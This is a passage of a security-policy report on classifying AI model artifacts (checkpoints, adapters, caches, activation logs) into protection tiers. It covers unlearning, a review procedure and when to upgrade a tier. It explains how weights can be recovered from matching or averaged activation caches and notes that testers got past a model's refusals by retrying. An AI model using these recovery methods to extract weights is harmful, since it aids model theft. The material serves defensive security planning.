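Publishing a model makes some of the files that depend on it harmless but makes others usable for the first time. Deleting a model has different effects, some of which depend on whether every copy is gone.

| Artifact | After the laboratory publishes the parent's weights | After it deletes the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints, no better than the parent | Nearly harmless | Still working models |
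| Patches leading to a newer, secret version | Anyone can apply them | Usable with any surviving older copy |
| Private adapter | Anyone can run it | Useless if no copy or close relative of its base survives |
| Dictionary for one layer | Harmless unless a safeguard uses it | Useless on the same condition |
| Matching cached inputs and outputs | No secret weights left to reveal | Could restore the deleted matrices |
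| Cached customer conversations | Much easier to read | Hard to read if no copy survives |
| Stored reasoning and full output scores | Anyone can generate similar data | Can still train a student |
| Encrypted copy of the parent | Harmless | Still the whole model for anyone with the key |

A lab that plans to publish a model should review its records before the release date. It can move most old checkpoints and dictionaries to a lower tier after the release, but it has to move private adapters and customer caches to a higher tier before outsiders get the weights.

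Deletion is harder to rely on. Under the EU code, protection ends with secure deletion, but someone may be able to recompute the weights from other files the lab still has, such as matching caches, an old checkpoint with all the later patches, or several merged variants from which Spectral DeTuning could recover the base. The lab should destroy or guard these files too. It also can't delete a copy that somebody has already stolen, so deletion is a weak reason to downgrade an adapter that holds months of training.

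### Removing dangerous knowledge

A variant that can't help with, say, biological weapons may not need its parent's controls, but to justify the downgrade, the laboratory has to remove the knowledge itself. Training the model to refuse isn't enough, because refusals are easy to remove. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by trying again.

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on dangerous text while staying good at everything else. A simple version minimises

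$$L_{keep} - \lambda L_{forget}$$

where *L*<sub>keep</sub> is the loss on ordinary text, *L*<sub>forget</sub> is the loss on dangerous text, and λ sets how much the second matters. The weakness is that the formula rewards bad predictions, whether or not the knowledge has gone. A small change that stops the knowledge from reaching the output would do, and a thief's fine-tuning might quickly undo a small change. The results of *A Few Steps Further*, in which continued training overcame most tamper-resistant defences, are a reason to expect this.

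Filtering removes dangerous text from the training data before pre-training. If the filter works, the model has no hidden knowledge for a thief to recover, and the thief has to teach it the dangerous material from scratch. But filtering can't fix an existing checkpoint without repeating the pre-training. A filter will also miss some documents, and a capable model may work out part of the missing material from ordinary science.

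A third approach is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a student that starts from random weights. The student should have little chance of picking up knowledge that remains in the teacher but doesn't appear in its outputs. Starting from random weights is essential because a student that started as a copy of the teacher would inherit whatever the unlearning failed to remove.

The laboratory can test all three by measuring how much additional training it takes to bring the knowledge back. It needs a comparison model that never learned the material, because almost any model improves when trained on it. The scores below are invented to show how to read such a test, and assume a four-option exam on which guessing gives 25%.

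| Model | Before further training | After 1 million tokens | After 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 65% | 71% |
| Fresh student of the unlearned model | 27% | 34% | 62% |
| Never trained on the subject | 26% | 31% | 60% |

Before further training, the unlearned model performs as poorly on the subject as the comparison model, which was never trained on it. After a million tokens of further training, the unlearned model has recovered most of what it lost, so the knowledge was still there and the model should keep its parent's tier. The student in this example relearns only slightly faster than the comparison model, as we would expect if the knowledge had really been removed. A real student might relearn faster, particularly if its teacher's answers still contained fragments of the dangerous material.

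Samwald and colleagues list filtering training data as a possible safety measure, and require companies to test the measures they rely on against attacks, including fine-tuning. Testers should also give the model a web browser and relevant papers, because much of the improvement in OpenAI's worst-case biology version of gpt-oss came from browsing, and a model that can't produce a protocol from memory may still be able to follow one that a thief supplies.

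Even completely removing a model's knowledge of one dangerous subject deals with only that danger. A frontier model that knows nothing about viruses may still be the best programmer or hacker available, and stealing it would still save a rival most of the cost of training. Removing knowledge alone will therefore rarely move a full-sized variant out of Tier 4. It is more useful for small student models that are in a high tier only because of one worrying skill.

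### Averaged, shortened and edited files

Researchers often need only part of a cache or log. Removing the rest can justify a lower tier, but the obvious ways of doing this don't always work.

Averaging hides individual tokens much better than it hides weights. If *y* = *Wx* for each token, then for any group of *k* tokens

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i = W\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i\right)$$

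so the averages are themselves matching inputs and outputs. Suppose a laboratory averages a billion tokens of the invented model's activations in groups of 1,000. That leaves a million pairs, about 61 times the 16,384 that a thief needs to solve for *W*. The averages protect the matrix properly only if there are far fewer of them than 16,384, or if nobody who has the averaged inputs can get the outputs for the same groups.

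Shortening the vectors has a similar problem, because each number in *y* depends on only one row of *W* and a thief can solve for each row separately. If the lab keeps the full inputs but only the first 4,096 of 16,384 output numbers, the thief still recovers a quarter of the matrix exactly. Shortening the inputs is more effective because it leaves unknown terms in each equation. The thief may still be able to estimate those terms if the missing numbers are closely related to the remaining ones.

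Dropping fields works well when the sensitive information has its own field. A log of a released model's answers, with the reasoning, scores and marks removed, may contain nothing that a customer couldn't buy. Deleting the username column from customer conversations achieves much less, because people also write names and passwords in their messages.

Combining two reduced files can also expose data that the reduction removed. Let *A* be the average of 1,000 activation vectors and *B* the average of the same vectors with one left out. Anyone who has both can compute the missing vector as 1000*A* − 999*B*. A project that publishes an updated average every time it adds a token would in effect publish every new vector.

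Before moving a reduced file to a lower tier, the laboratory should give a team that file and everything else its future users can open, and ask the team to recover the original weights or text. The laboratory has the original, so it can measure how close the team gets. For a log, it can train one student model on the full version and another on the reduced version. If the second student is nearly as good, the cuts haven't removed what a rival would want. The original file stays in its current tier whatever the result.

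### A review procedure

A full review is expensive. Samwald and colleagues consider a period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations of systemic risks. A laboratory can't spend that long on every adapter, but it can review a whole class of files once, such as all checkpoints before a certain number of training tokens, and add the result to its classification guide. A review could go like this:

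1. The person who wants the file explains why its tier should be lower and what the project needs it for.
2. The laboratory names an owner for the decision who doesn't work on that project. The EU code suggests a similar separation among executives, where the person who monitors risk management doesn't also run research or product development.
3. Testers attack the file as a thief would. They fine-tune it within the 1% budget, start from the version with the fewest safeguards, and allow it tools and repeated attempts. If the argument rests on an open model, they put the same effort into that model.
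4. They search the records for files that would become dangerous in combination with this one, including files already in lower tiers, with customers, published or known to have leaked.
5. The owner adds a safety margin and decides. The code's own margin has to allow for improvements after the test, for tests that miss part of a model's ability, and for safeguards that fail.
6. The owner records the reason, the results, the open model used for comparison and the date of the next review. Six months is a sensible maximum, since that is how often the code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models if those models have changed.

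A comparison is most likely to go wrong at step 3. OpenAI put less effort into the rival open models than into gpt-oss, and AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated what open models could do. Underestimating open models is fairly safe in a downgrade review because it delays the downgrade. Putting more effort into the open model than into the laboratory's own file is more dangerous because it can lead to a premature downgrade.

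### Why mistakes are lopsided

A laboratory that keeps a harmless file in Tier 4 can move it down later, but if it moves a dangerous file to Tier 2 and someone copies it, moving the file back doesn't retrieve the copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave much the same reason for presuming that it would refuse most export licences for weights. It said that even one diversion could do extreme damage, and that stopping the weights from spreading around the world would then be difficult.

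A rough calculation shows how this should affect a decision. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that a checkpoint is much more valuable than it looks. Moving it to a lower tier would raise the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, and the theft of a valuable checkpoint would cost the laboratory $200 million. The expected loss is

$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times \$200\text{ million} = \$200{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

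Keeping the checkpoint restricted takes three researchers five hours a week each. At $100 an hour, that is $78,000 a year, which is less than the $200,000 expected loss at an estimated 5% risk, so the checkpoint should stay in its current tier. If tests then lower the estimate to 1%, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the downgrade makes sense. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any harm to the public, which would favour caution.

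Restriction isn't fully reversible either, because researchers can't recover the time they lose. A safety study may come too late to matter if it finishes after its model has gone out of use. Leaks are harder to reverse, which is a good reason to restrict a file until someone has tested it, but not to delay the test. The laboratory should therefore set a deadline for each review.

### When a tier should go up again

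A downgrade depends on facts that can change, so the lab can list the likely changes in advance and link each one to the files it would affect.

| Event | Files to check first |
|---|---|
| A base model leaks | Its private adapters, customer caches and later weight patches |
| Someone finds a new way to recover weights or text | Merged variants, caches, transcoders and reduced files |
| Testers find a new dangerous capability, or a cheaper way to bring one out | Checkpoints, variants and students of the same model |
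| A project saves or downgrades a file that completes a pair | Both files |
| An open model proves weaker than its scores suggested | Every file downgraded by comparison with it |
| Engineers start to use a probe or dictionary in a live safeguard | The probe or dictionary, with its labels |

New recovery methods are the hardest of these to foresee. Before Horwitz and colleagues published Spectral DeTuning in 2024, a lab could reasonably have thought that merging an adapter into the weights hid the base model. Someone on the security team should follow this research and rerun the relevant tests when a better attack appears.

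The EU code covers a related case, in which a company has treated a model as safe because it resembles a reference model. If the reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped. That is far too long for an adapter that a thief could copy in minutes. A laboratory should restrict the file on the day of the event and retest it afterwards, because a few days of unnecessary restriction does little harm.

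The new tier protects only the copies the lab still controls. Staff should use the access logs to list everyone who opened or copied the file while it was in the lower tier, delete stray copies, and treat any copy they can't find as stolen. If the investigation shows a serious breach, such as the theft of model weights, a company that has signed the code must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.
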